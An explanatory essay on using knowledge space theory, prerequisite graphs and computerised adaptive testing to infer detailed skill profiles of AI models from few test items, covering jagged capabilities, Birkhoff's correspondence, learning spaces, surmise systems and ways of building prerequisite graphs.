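# Knowledge space theory and adaptive testing as a design for AI capability evaluations

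## What a capability profile is and why uneven models make one hard to infer

Knowledge space theory and computerised adaptive testing are methods from educational testing for learning a lot about a person from a few questions. Knowledge space theory describes what someone knows as a set of mastered skills, in which an advanced skill appears only with the simpler skills it requires. Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far. Researchers who evaluate AI models have begun to borrow from both, because combining them could show in detail what a model can and cannot do without a test of every skill, which is usually impractical.

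Evaluators usually give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, and report the percentage it gets right. Two models that both score 70% may have failed on quite different questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which breaks accuracy down by subject and by skill, describes pairs of models with nearly equal totals and different strengths. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on machine learning questions, models often rank differently on a single competency than they do on average. Looking at one benchmark at a time doesn't help much either. Most benchmarks draw on several abilities at once, according to *Benchmark Profiling* (2025), and benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different mixtures, so a low score does not reveal which ability was missing.

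A skill profile, or capability profile, replaces a single overall score with a statement about each skill. In *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), a profile lists a model's abilities, its typical failures and the circumstances in which those abilities help. It also records uncertainty and coverage, since some entries have much better evidence than others. Developers can use a profile to decide what to fix, and users can use it to choose a model. The argument for profiles is stronger still for safety. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that is very persuasive but poor on facts with one that is good at cyberattacks and has safeguards that are easy to talk it out of. The two models pose different dangers but could have the same average score across all skills.

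Filling in a profile by testing every skill on it would take a great many questions, because the lists of skills are long. The European Commission's catalogue of occupational skills, one of the lists that Morris and colleagues consider, has about 14,000 entries. At ten questions per entry, testing one model once would take about 140,000 questions.

Questions have also become expensive, because many are now long tasks that a model works through as an agent, using tools over many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, at several hundred dollars for a frontier model. A pass over the related SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of the three models compared, and a development team may need dozens of passes. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark on translating advanced mathematics into the computer-checkable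 language Lean, cost $125,606 for nine models on 341 tasks. About 62% of that money went to failed runs, and more than half of the total went to tasks that at most one model solved. An evaluator who could have predicted some of those failures would have saved a good deal of money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adds that such costs put benchmarking out of reach for many academic and independent groups and have shifted the work to private firms that can afford it.

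### Items, skills and validity

An item is one test question or task whose answer is scored, usually as right or wrong. A skill is what a group of items have in common. Solving quadratic equations with whole-number coefficients is a skill, and one particular equation is an item that exercises it. (Knowledge space theorists call the type of problem an item and the particular question an instance.) The evaluator observes only item scores and credits the model with the skill if its success rate clears a mastery threshold, which the evaluator has to choose.

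One skill can also be a prerequisite of another. Solving linear equations is a prerequisite of solving quadratic ones if everyone who has mastered quadratic equations has also mastered linear ones. Whether this is true depends on the test takers, so an assumed prerequisite can be wrong.

A test is valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for tests of traits that no one can observe, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several aspects of construct validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its results predict later performance.

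An evaluator who tests linear equations directly needs only good items on linear equations. If the evaluator tests only quadratic equations and infers the model's skill at linear equations, the assumption that quadratic equations require linear ones must also hold for that model. If it doesn't, the inferred profile can be false even when the items are flawless. Checking this assumption requires the model's answer to every item, so a published average is not enough.

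### Two traditions and the bargain they share

Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne founded knowledge space theory with a 1985 paper. In a later survey, *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015), they recall doubting whether competence could be measured at all and finding the results of standardised tests far too coarse to be useful. The SAT, the American college admission test, sorted people into a few dozen ordered classes. Doignon and Falmagne proposed instead to identify a student's knowledge state, the exact set of problem types that the student has mastered. Some problem types are prerequisites for others, so only some sets are possible states, and the collection of possible states is the knowledge structure. There are still far more states than test scores. In an example with 37 types of algebra problem, they count 217 different states with exactly 25 types mastered, and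 a conventional test would presumably give them all the same score. In 1994, a team at the University of California, Irvine, began building the theory into ALEKS, a tutoring system that millions of students have since used. Its beginning algebra course covers up to about 650 problem types, and an assessment takes 25 to 35 questions.

Weiss, in *Introduction to CAT*, traces adaptive testing to the intelligence test that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published in 1905. Binet assigned each item to the age at which about half the children got it right. The examiner started near the child's own age, moved up or down according to the answers, and stopped after finding one level where the child got everything right and another where the child got everything wrong. In 1973 Weiss, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed a version that needed a computer because it changed level after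 every item. Later systems mostly use item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the chance of a right answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The American military started work on an adaptive entrance test in 1979 and put it into limited use in 1992. The SAT became adaptive in 2023 and 2024. Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, conclude from half a century of studies that the method can at least halve the length of a test without loss of precision. But the result is normally a position on a scale, so adaptive testing of this kind does not by itself produce a profile.

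Knowledge space theory and ordinary adaptive testing both reduce the number of questions needed by making assumptions about how skills are related. Knowledge space theory assumes that some skills are prerequisites for others. A right answer on quadratic equations is then evidence that the student can solve linear ones, and a wrong answer on linear equations is evidence that the student can't solve quadratic ones, so the evaluator can skip many questions. Ordinary adaptive testing assumes a common scale of difficulty. If items run from easy to hard in much the same order for everybody, a test taker's position on the scale is enough to predict their answers to items they weren't given.

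Adaptive testing shortens a test only after a good deal of preparation. It needs a bank of items whose difficulty has been calibrated on the answers of many earlier test takers. Doignon and Falmagne describe building a knowledge structure as enormously demanding, and the work relies on expert teachers and large stores of assessment data. The teachers' knowledge and the data both concern human students, so an evaluator who applies the finished structure to an AI model is assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the same regularities hold.

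### What people mean by a jagged frontier

The main reason to doubt the bet is called the jagged frontier. Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase in 2023 for a field experiment with management consultants. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, he explains that it meant that AI does some work extremely well and other work extremely badly, in a pattern that does not match human intuitions of difficulty. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a diagram in which a line joins tasks that seem about equally hard to people, with some of those tasks well inside what models can do and others outside it. The comparison with people is essential. Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as the human population, however uneven it is.

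Other authors use "jagged" more broadly. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, list uses that range from differences between types of task to larger models doing worse than smaller ones and longer reasoning lowering accuracy. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) objects that the word remains only a description until we know which intermediate results a task requires and whether the system computes them. This loose usage is a problem for inferring skills from other skills, because the word covers at least three patterns that affect the inference very differently: uneven domains, prerequisite violations and unstable answers.

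When most people call a model uneven, they mean that its ability varies by domain. It may be excellent at organic chemistry and poor at contract law. Knowledge space theory allows for this without adjustment, even if few people would show the same combination, because a knowledge state can contain either of two skills without the other when no prerequisite connects them. The test does have to be longer, since answers about chemistry give little or no information about law and each subject needs its own questions. A single ability scale handles such a model worse. If the model passes hard chemistry items and fails easy legal ones, its estimated ability falls somewhere in between, too low for chemistry and too high for law. Morris and colleagues make the same point about forecasting, arguing that capabilities would be fairly easy to extrapolate if the frontier were smooth, but that when it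 is jagged, an observer who tracks only the general level will miss the spikes.

A prerequisite violation is success on an advanced skill together with failure on a skill it requires. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets 3 × 3 right and 3 + 3 wrong. In knowledge space theory, if addition is a prerequisite of multiplication, no state in the structure contains multiplication without addition, so an assessment based on that structure cannot return such a state, whatever the model answers. If the evaluator asks about multiplication first, gets a right answer and skips addition, the profile will wrongly include addition, which is a false mastery. If the evaluator starts with addition, gets a wrong answer and skips multiplication, the profile will wrongly omit multiplication, which is a false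 absence. Either profile looks orderly because the evaluator skipped the question that would have exposed the error. In a safety evaluation, a false absence could be the worse error if the skipped skill is dangerous.

Cui and colleagues argue that mathematical prerequisites should apply to machines too, because the steps of a calculation are part of mathematics, not human psychology. A system that gets a multiplication right but fails the addition it depends on has therefore probably memorised the answer or matched a surface pattern. This is a reasonable standard for a reliable reasoner, but it is weaker as a prediction of test results, since a memorised answer earns the same point as a reasoned one. Also, not every prerequisite is a matter of logic. The theory calls the link between problems a surmise relation, because a teacher who sees a student fail one problem may surmise that the student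 would also fail another. Some of those surmises could hold only because schools teach one topic before the other, and language models do not follow a school curriculum.

Unstable answers also make a capability profile hard to infer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) calls a model jagged if it answers one prompt correctly but is confidently wrong after a small change in phrasing, context or format. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark normally hides this instability, because it puts each question in one fixed wording and records one outcome. Knowledge space theory assumes that a student has a definite knowledge state and treats instability as noise. Falmagne and Doignon added probabilities to the theory in 1988 to allow for slips, which are wrong answers on something the student has mastered, and lucky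 guesses, which are right answers on something the student has not.

That description fits a careless student but may not fit a language model. A format that causes an error may cause it every time, so repeating the item in the same words will not average the error out. It is also unclear whether a model that solves a problem in three wordings out of five should count as having mastered it. Faghih and colleagues distinguish what a model can sometimes do from what its users can depend on, and which of two models looks better can change depending on whether the evaluator requires one success in five or five in five. There may be no fact about mastery until the evaluator sets that threshold. Someone worried about misuse would probably set it low, since one success can be enough to do harm, while someone who wants to rely on the model would set it high.

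In practice the patterns are easy to confuse. A model that answers one multiplication item correctly and one addition item incorrectly may have violated a prerequisite, but it may also have guessed the product or misunderstood the wording of the addition item. The evaluator's list of prerequisites may also be wrong and link two independent skills, in which case the apparent violation is only an uneven domain. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator has to test the skills that the inference was supposed to let them skip, using more items and more varied wording. Each added item reduces how much the inference shortens the test.

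## Knowledge states and prerequisite relations

In knowledge space theory, the domain is the set of skills that an assessment covers, and a knowledge state is the subset that a test taker has mastered. Five skills give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, because each skill is either mastered or not, and each additional skill doubles the number. The knowledge structure is the set of combinations that the prerequisites allow. It always contains the empty set, for a test taker who has mastered nothing, and the full domain, for one who has mastered everything.

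Heller (2023), in *Special issue on knowledge structures*, treats knowledge states as latent because an evaluator must infer them from answers that slips and lucky guesses may distort. Cui and colleagues use a simpler definition for language models, in which the state is the set of questions a model got right. An evaluator can see this state directly from the results, but the definition counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

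Take a domain of five mathematical skills: addition (*a*), multiplication (*b*), fractions (*c*), linear equations (*d*) and quadratic equations (*e*). Suppose that multiplication requires addition, that fractions and linear equations each require multiplication, and that quadratic equations require linear ones. As a graph, the arrows are *a* → *b*, *b* → *c*, *b* → *d* and *d* → *e*. Only 8 of the 32 combinations respect all four arrows:

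∅, {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, d, e}, {a, b, c, d, e}

The list excludes {a, c} because it has fractions without multiplication, and {a, b, e} because it has quadratic equations without linear ones.

The reduction can be much greater in larger domains. Doignon and Falmagne's algebra example, with 37 problem types, has 4,615 states out of about 137 billion combinations, or roughly one in 30 million. How much a structure rules out depends on the prerequisites as well as the number of skills. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (Steiner and Hochweber, 2026) uses two school mathematics domains with seven tasks each, but one has 23 states and the other has 11. If no skill required any other, all 32 combinations of the five skills would be possible. If linear equations also required fractions, the five skills would form a single chain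 with only six states. A test taker's state would then be a position on a line, much as in ordinary adaptive testing.

### Birkhoff's correspondence

A knowledge structure is a knowledge space if it is closed under union, meaning that whenever *K* and *L* are states, *K* ∪ *L* (the set of skills found in either) is also a state. A quasi-ordinal space is a knowledge space that is also closed under intersection, so *K* ∩ *L* (the set of skills found in both) is a state too. The five-skill structure has both properties. For example, the union of {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} is {a, b, c, d}, their intersection is {a, b}, and both are on the list.

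The prerequisite relation describes the same structure in terms of skills. The notation *p* ≤ *q* means that every test taker who has mastered *q* has also mastered *p*. The relation is reflexive, since each skill is its own prerequisite. It is also transitive, so if fractions require multiplication and multiplication requires addition, then fractions require addition. A relation with these two properties is a quasi order. Two skills can be prerequisites for each other, in which case every state contains both or neither, and an evaluator gains nothing by testing both.

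In 1937 the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff proved that quasi-ordinal spaces and quasi orders on the same domain correspond one to one. *Probabilistic Knowledge Space Theory* gives the translation in both directions:

- From the relation to the states: *K* is a state exactly when, for every pair *p* ≤ *q*, if *q* is in *K* then *p* is in *K*.
- From the states to the relation: *p* ≤ *q* exactly when every state that contains *q* also contains *p*.

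The theorem matters because a graph of prerequisites determines exactly which profiles are possible. Nobody could list or check millions of states by hand, but an expert can consider whether one skill requires another. Since no arrow joins fractions and linear equations, the graph allows a test taker to have either without the other. As long as the space is quasi-ordinal, any disagreement about which profiles are possible is a disagreement about particular arrows. Someone who thinks {a, b, d} is impossible has to add an arrow, and someone who finds a test taker in {a, c} has to remove one.

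### Learning spaces and fringes

Birkhoff's theorem concerns which states exist and is silent on how a learner moves between them. Two further axioms, which Eric Cosyn and Hasan Uzun introduced in 2009, define a learning space:

- Learning smoothness: if *K* ⊂ *L* are states, there is a chain of states *K* = *K*₀ ⊂ *K*₁ ⊂ … ⊂ *K*ₙ = *L* in which each state has exactly one more skill than the one before. A learner can therefore get from *K* to *L* one skill at a time.
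- Learning consistency: if *K* ⊂ *L* are states and *K* ∪ {*q*} is a state, then *L* ∪ {*q*} is a state. Knowing more never prevents anyone from learning something new.

The five-skill structure satisfies both axioms. A learner in {a, b} can reach the full domain by learning the other three skills in any order that puts *d* before *e*. The learner can study fractions next, and can still do so after learning linear and quadratic equations. A structure with two skills whose only states are "neither" and "both" would violate smoothness.

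Closure under union follows from the two axioms, so anyone who accepts them does not have to defend it separately. Falmagne (2008) proves in *Projections of a Learning Space* that restricting every state to a subset of the skills gives another learning space. Without multiplication and fractions, the example becomes the chain ∅, {a}, {a, d}, {a, d, e}. Linear equations still require addition, even though the skill that connected them has been removed.

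The inner fringe of a knowledge state *K* contains each mastered skill *q* for which *K* without *q* is still a state. These are the skills the learner could have learned last. The outer fringe contains each missing skill *q* for which *K* ∪ {*q*} is a state. These are the skills the learner is ready to learn next.

| State | Inner fringe | Outer fringe |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | a |
| {a} | a | b |
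| {a, b} | b | c, d |
| {a, b, c} | c | d |
| {a, b, d} | d | c, e |
| {a, b, c, d} | c, d | e |
| {a, b, d, e} | e | c |
| {a, b, c, d, e} | c, e | none |

No two rows have the same pair of fringes. Doignon and Falmagne state the general theorem that, in a learning space, the two fringes together identify the state. Two short lists can therefore describe a profile with hundreds of mastered skills, and anyone who has the graph can recover the full profile from them.

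For human learners, researchers can also check whether the outer fringe predicts what a learner is ready to learn next. Doignon and Falmagne report an analysis of 1,940,473 occasions on which pupils using ALEKS for elementary school mathematics tried to learn a problem type from their outer fringe. The median estimated success rate was 93%, which is good evidence that the structure in ALEKS suits the people who use it. A finished AI model does not normally learn during an evaluation, so its outer fringe is only a list of the skills it lacks despite having all their prerequisites.

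Computing a fringe is mechanical once the prerequisite relation is known. Steiner and Hochweber asked six language models to name the complete outer fringe for each of 50 states in four domains about linear functions. The models gave exactly the right set 61.3% of the time when the prompt contained only descriptions of the tasks, and 96.3% of the time when it also contained the prerequisite relation. The reference answers came from structures for Swiss secondary schools, and a different curriculum might order some tasks differently, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that a model misunderstood the mathematics.

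### Skills with more than one route

Closure under intersection implies that each skill has a single fixed set of prerequisites. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990), in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces*, call this "certainly absurd in general". A student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns may be using determinants, inverting a matrix, or adding and subtracting the equations. A correct answer shows that the student knows at least one of these methods, but not which.

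Surmise systems remove the restriction by giving each skill one or more clauses. A clause for a skill contains the skill itself and one set of other skills sufficient to support it, and a state that contains the skill must contain at least one of its clauses in full. Three conditions keep the system coherent:

- Every clause for *q* contains *q*.
- If a clause for *q* contains another skill *r*, it also contains some clause for *r*, so that the clause includes everything needed to reach *r*.
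- No clause for *q* contains another clause for *q*, since the extra skills in the larger one would be unnecessary.

On a finite domain, surmise systems correspond one to one to knowledge spaces, just as quasi orders correspond to quasi-ordinal spaces. Koppen and Doignon (1990) describe surmise systems as a slight variant of AND/OR graphs, in which a goal can have several alternative routes and each route can have several necessary parts. Falmagne and colleagues give a school example in which a student can reach the problem "What is 30% of 34?" through multiplying either whole numbers or fractions. Their five-problem test has 10 states under a plausible relation with fixed prerequisites and 15 in the version that allows alternatives.

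Language models often have more than one route to a skill. Suppose a model can solve quadratic equations (*e*) by passing them to a computer algebra program, and the domain includes the use of that program as a sixth skill, *f*, with no prerequisites. Quadratic equations then have two clauses, {a, b, d, e} and {e, f}. The resulting knowledge space has 20 states and is not closed under intersection, because both clauses are states but their intersection, {e}, is not.

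No ordinary prerequisite graph can represent these 20 states. If the evaluator keeps the arrow from linear to quadratic equations, the graph allows 16 states and excludes the 4 in which the model relies on the program and cannot solve linear equations. If the evaluator deletes the arrow, the graph allows 24 states, including 4 in which the model solves quadratic equations without having mastered either linear equations or the program. The surmise system supports a weaker but correct inference that a model which solves quadratic equations has mastered either linear equations or the program. To conclude that the model can solve linear equations, the evaluator has to establish that the program was not available or test linear equations directly.

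Memorisation is harder to accommodate because it may not require any other skill in the domain. If a model could recall the solution to every quadratic equation on the test, {e} would be a clause by itself. The third condition would then eliminate {a, b, d, e}, which contains {e}, and quadratic equations would have no prerequisites. The original five-skill domain would have 12 states instead of 8, and an evaluator could infer nothing about the other skills from success on quadratic equations. However, a skill in this theory is a type of problem, so a model that recalls the answer to one quadratic equation but fails on new ones has not mastered the skill, and its correct answer is closer to a lucky guess.

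Alternative routes also change how evidence about one skill affects belief in another. Matayoshi and Uzun, in *Learning, Forgetting, and the Correlation of Knowledge in Knowledge Space Theory*, study the condition that knowing more items never makes a student less likely to know another. They prove that a structure satisfying this condition must be closed under both union and intersection, and their student data seem to support the condition. The algebra program example violates it. If a model solves quadratic equations and cannot use the program, it must be able to solve linear equations. If it can use the program, that conclusion is no longer certain, so having one more skill makes another less likely.

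### What the mathematics leaves open

The correspondences and the fringe theorem are proved for any test taker whose possible states form the right kind of structure. They do not show that a particular structure describes particular test takers, so *Probabilistic Knowledge Space Theory* defines the possible states relative to a population of reference. Falmagne and colleagues give the example of a student who can name five of the nine US Supreme Court justices and so most likely also knows the vice president's name. A model trained on legal documents might not follow this pattern.

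A knowledge state also records only what the test taker can do, not how they do it. Falmagne and colleagues attach "no cognitive interpretation" to their concepts, so a model that solves quadratic equations by algebra and one that uses a program can be in the same state. This is useful to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can accomplish with its tools, but it makes predicting the model's performance without them harder, unless the domain includes tool use as a skill.

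The assumptions about learning fit a trained model less naturally. Smoothness and consistency describe a student who adds skills one at a time and is never worse off for having learned more. Matayoshi and Uzun note that forgetting has received relatively little attention in the theory. An evaluator who wants only a profile of a finished model doesn't need assumptions about how it learned, but without them the two fringes are no longer guaranteed to identify the state.

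Closure under union is open to dispute even for people. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) found it a particularly appealing postulate, and the 1990 paper defends it by imagining a group who talk to each other until one of them knows everything the group knows. The same paper also gives counterexamples. Two world-class mathematicians may work in such different fields that nobody will ever master both. Or suppose one problem requires abilities *w* and *x*, another requires *y* and *z*, and a third requires *w* and *y*. Anyone who can solve the first two can also solve the third, so the state containing only the first two should never occur, although closure under union requires that state to be included.

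Falmagne and colleagues reply that a few fictitious states do little harm, because the aim is a structure that includes every real test taker's state. The reply is stronger for AI models than for students. The argument that a test taker must also be able to solve the third problem assumes that anyone who has two abilities can combine them, but a model might fail to do so. The supposedly fictitious state would then be real. Including it might require an extra question, but an assessment that leaves it out can never identify it.

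## Where a prerequisite graph for AI skills comes from

Nobody had to justify the arrows in the five-skill example, but an evaluator who draws a graph of real skills does. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "prerequisite" for at least four relations. Take subtraction and long division:

- Logical dependence: solving one problem involves solving the other. The written method of long division includes a subtraction at every step.
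- Teaching order: schools teach subtraction before long division.
- Statistical implication: in a set of test results, nearly everyone who gets long division right also gets subtraction right.
- Dependence in training: a model learns long division only after it has learned subtraction, or learns it much more slowly without it.

For schoolchildren the first three usually occur together, but not always. Suppose a school teaches Roman numerals just before long division. Long division doesn't use Roman numerals, so the teaching order exists without a logical dependence. If the pupils take a test that summer, nearly all who can divide may also be able to read Roman numerals, which is a statistical implication. Ten years later, many can still divide but have forgotten the numerals, so only the teaching order remains. Dependence in training can also occur alone. A model might manage to learn Icelandic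 from a small amount of text only because it already knows related languages, while Icelandic children need no other language first.

An evaluator can skip the subtraction items in an adaptive test only if the statistical implication holds among the models being tested. The other three relations are only reasons to expect that it does, and some are better reasons than others. Steiner and Hochweber distinguish two kinds of link in school mathematics. In the first, one skill involves another, as finding the equation of a linear function from its graph involves identifying the slope and the intercept. The second only reflects the order in which a curriculum or classroom teaches the skills. A link of the first kind may well hold for a language model, at least if the model works the problem out, but there is little reason to expect the same of the second kind.

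### Asking experts

The oldest method is to ask experienced teachers. Koppen and Doignon developed a procedure in which teachers answer questions about problems instead of knowledge states. The teacher imagines a student who has just failed one problem and judges whether that student is practically certain to fail another, ignoring slips and lucky guesses. If the teacher answers yes, the first problem is treated as a prerequisite of the second, and this rules out every knowledge state that contains the second without the first.

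The expert can skip many questions because their answers follow from earlier ones. If failing multiplication means failing linear equations, and failing linear equations means failing quadratic ones, then failing multiplication means failing quadratic equations. Negative answers can also make questions unnecessary. If failing multiplication means failing fractions but does not mean failing addition, then failing fractions cannot mean failing addition either. Falmagne and colleagues report that, for 24 high school algebra problems, the expert had to answer only 196 of the 552 possible questions about pairs. Those answers reduced the 16,777,216 possible combinations of problems to 949 knowledge states.

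Questions about pairs of problems can't represent a skill with alternative routes, so the expert also has to consider groups of problems. In the algebra program example, the expert would be asked whether a model that can neither solve linear equations nor use the program is certain to fail quadratic equations. Koppen and Doignon's correspondence theorem implies that the answers to all such questions determine a knowledge space exactly. With 24 problems there are about 201 million such questions, but the expert finished the procedure in about seven hours, so nearly all the answers must have followed from earlier ones. The resulting knowledge space had 312 states.

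An expert who runs out of time can safely stop early. Koppen (1989) explains in *Ordinal Data Analysis* that an unfinished procedure keeps some states that nobody is in, which slows the assessment, but it does not lose any real ones. A mistaken yes is more serious because it eliminates real states and may lead to further mistaken inferences. Cosyn and Thiéry (2000) describe the querying algorithms in *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure* as very sensitive to such mistakes, and add that an expert's structure may differ greatly from the population's. They therefore add a mechanism for catching careless answers and then refine the structure using the assessments of many people. In simulations, they could recover the correct structure.

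The mismatch between experts' judgments and the population is likely to be worse for AI. A mathematics teacher has seen hundreds of students fail in familiar ways, but nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month. An evaluator could ask experts about language models instead of students, but an honest expert would often have to answer no, because "practically certain" is a high bar. The resulting graph would be safe but would have too few arrows to shorten the test much.

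### Mining answer data

Test results can replace some of the expert's judgements. Doignon and Falmagne consider experts useful on pairs of problems but less reliable on larger groups, for which the builders of ALEKS turned to their own assessment data. For problems *r*, *t* and *q*, they estimate the probability that a student who fails both *r* and *t* also fails *q*. If it exceeds a chosen threshold θ,

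P(*q* wrong | *r* and *t* wrong) > θ,

they treat the answer to the corresponding expert question as yes, unless eliminating the states would break the axioms of a learning space. In domains with several hundred problem types, this step removed 99% of the false states that the questions about pairs had left. Item tree analysis is a related family of methods for pairs. The analyst counts the people who solved *q* but failed *p*, and accepts *p* as a prerequisite of *q* if there are few enough of them.

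A high conditional failure rate may only mean that *q* is hard. If 97% of test takers fail *q*, then about 97% of those who fail an unrelated problem will also fail *q*, and a 95% threshold would wrongly count the unrelated problem as a prerequisite. This could easily happen in a benchmark with many problems at the limit of what models can do, so the analyst should compare the conditional rate with the overall failure rate.

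There are also far fewer models than students. Suppose that 20 models fail linear equations and all 20 also fail quadratic equations. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is still possible that about 14% of models that fail linear equations can solve quadratic ones. This calculation assumes that the models are independent, which successive versions of one model are not. Cui and colleagues suggest that shared training data may explain why the open models they tested tended to solve the same questions.

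Using data from people avoids the shortage, but people are again the wrong population. Falmagne and colleagues reduced the 15 states of their five-problem example to nine and could still explain the answers of 397 New York high school students. The six discarded states were too rare among those students to matter statistically, but a language model could be in one of them.

### Borrowing a curriculum

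An evaluator can use a published curriculum instead of consulting experts. The New York State mathematics standards list 480 concepts in 148 clusters and 63 domains, and experts have already specified the prerequisites, an average of 1.58 per concept. But benchmarks consist of questions, so someone has to match the questions to the concepts. Cui and colleagues did this for 4,118 questions from a data set that also records the answers of 18,066 students.

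They gave GPT-4.1-mini each question with its solution and asked it to choose the required concepts from the standards. To keep the prompts short, the model first chose among the clusters and then among the concepts inside the chosen clusters. The researchers then derived links between questions from these tags. If *C*(*q*) is the set of concepts tagged on question *q*, then *q*₁ is a prerequisite of *q*₂ if and only if

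for every concept *a* in *C*(*q*₁), there is a concept *b* in *C*(*q*₂) such that *a* ≤ *b*.

For one question to be a prerequisite of another, every concept in the first must be a prerequisite of some concept in the second. In the five-skill example, a multiplication question is a prerequisite of a fractions question, but a question that requires both multiplication and linear equations is not, because fractions do not require linear equations. Under this rule, each question has an average of 16.4 prerequisites.

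To avoid false links, Cui and colleagues chose this rule over a weaker one that requires only one matching pair of concepts. The choice probably made little difference. Questions have 1.07 tags on average, so most presumably have only one, and the two rules are identical when the first question has only one tag. Missing tags can also create false links. If a question requires fractions and geometry but is tagged only with fractions, the rule doesn't check geometry, and the question becomes a prerequisite of everything that builds on fractions. Cui and colleagues discard questions with no tags, but this doesn't remove questions that are missing only some of their tags.

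The tags are often wrong. The researchers checked 400 questions by hand and accepted the tags on 317 (79.3%). They also tried the method on 325 example problems from the standards, each of which comes with its official concept. GPT-4.1-mini chose the right concept for 192, a wrong one for 74 and none for 59, so it was right on 59% of all the examples and 72% of those it tagged. A link depends on the tags at both ends. If tagging errors are independent, an accuracy of 79.3% means that only about 63% of links join two correctly tagged questions, and an accuracy of 72% would reduce this to about 52%. Some of the other links will be right by luck.

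Cui and colleagues give an example of an imperfect tag. A question asks how many trees fit along a 24-metre road if they stand 4 metres apart with none at either end. The model tagged it with a concept about measuring length with equal units, but the hard part is realising that six intervals leave room for only five trees. Under that tag, someone who answers "six" would appear to have trouble with measurement.

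Even correct tags don't show how difficult a question is. One question in the data set has a car leave town A at 40 km/h and another leave town B, 350 km away, two hours later at 50 km/h, and asks when they meet. GPT-4.1-mini tagged it as a two-step word problem, which Cui and colleagues accept as accurate, although the solution takes about five steps. Their rule makes this question a prerequisite of every question on a concept that builds on two-step problems, however easy those questions are. A learner who solves one of the easy questions but fails the one about the cars appears to violate a prerequisite. This matters because Cui and colleagues use the graph to test whether models' answers are consistent with it. They acknowledge that a prerequisite may be much harder than the question that supposedly depends on it, but their rule does not correct for this.

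It is also unclear whether two questions on the same concept count as prerequisites of each other. Cui and colleagues define the relation between concepts as a partial order, in which every concept is its own prerequisite. Taken literally, their formula makes any two questions with the same single tag prerequisites of each other. But a separate experiment of theirs treats "same skill" and "prerequisite" questions as different categories, so they may have meant to exclude such pairs. If the graph includes them, some apparent violations only show that a model is inconsistent within one skill.

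### Asking a language model

Many skills that evaluators care about are not in any school curriculum, but a language model can easily propose prerequisites for almost any skill. Le and Abel (2025) tested the quality of such proposals in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* They gave 13 models the names and descriptions of 3,196 skills from the European Commission's catalogue, asked for each skill's prerequisites, and compared the answers with the catalogue's own links by text similarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on overall similarity in meaning, at 0.71, and Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on BERTScore, which matches the texts piece by piece, at 0.83.

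Le and Abel's measures can't establish their conclusion that the best models agree closely with the experts. Two lists about the same subject will look similar even if they name different skills. All 13 models scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on BERTScore, which may mean that the measure barely distinguishes good lists from mediocre ones. The study also gives no score for a random list or one from a neighbouring subject, so it is hard to know whether 0.83 is high. The reference links are debatable too. The catalogue records which skills are essential for which others, and for supervising correctional procedures the expert list includes staff management and safety protocols. A supervisor needs to know these on the job, but might well learn them while learning to supervise.

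Steiner and Hochweber's test is stricter because a model must name the outer fringe of a state exactly. They collected 2,400 responses under four prompts, with the tasks listed in two different orders. When the prompt contained only descriptions of the tasks, the models averaged 61.3% accuracy, and the best, Claude Fable 5, reached 76%. Asking the models to work out the prerequisite graph first raised the average only to 62.8%, a difference that could be chance. In the domain about slopes, it lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 25.8%. With the correct graph in the prompt, accuracy on slopes was 98.5%. The models were evidently much better at using a graph than at producing one that matched the Swiss reference.

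These percentages do not measure the accuracy of the graphs, because a wrong graph can still give the right next steps for a particular state. In about 15% of comparisons, the recommendation differed when the same tasks were listed in a different order, although some of this may be random variation.

Giving the model official documents to work from may help, but someone still has to check the prerequisite links. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that turns curriculum documents into a graph of concepts for about $1.19 per chapter before human review. The system checks its lists of concepts and skills against rules and textbooks, but it does not check the prerequisite links this way. Even a perfectly extracted curriculum would describe how people learn, and a language model asked for prerequisites has probably learned them mostly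 from text about human education.

### Building tasks from known parts

An evaluator can also write tasks whose prerequisites are known in advance. Falmagne and colleagues describe the principle that if *f*(*p*) is the set of skills that problem *p* requires, then *p* is a prerequisite of *q* whenever *f*(*p*) ⊆ *f*(*q*). For an existing problem, someone has to judge which skills are in the set, but an evaluator writing a composite task can choose them. One task might be to find a distance in a table, another to convert miles into kilometres, and the composite to find a distance in the table and convert it. The arrows from the two parts to the composite are then logical dependences. If every item uses new numbers, a model can't rely on a memorised answer. Researchers can also use such tasks to follow the order in which a model acquires skills during training.

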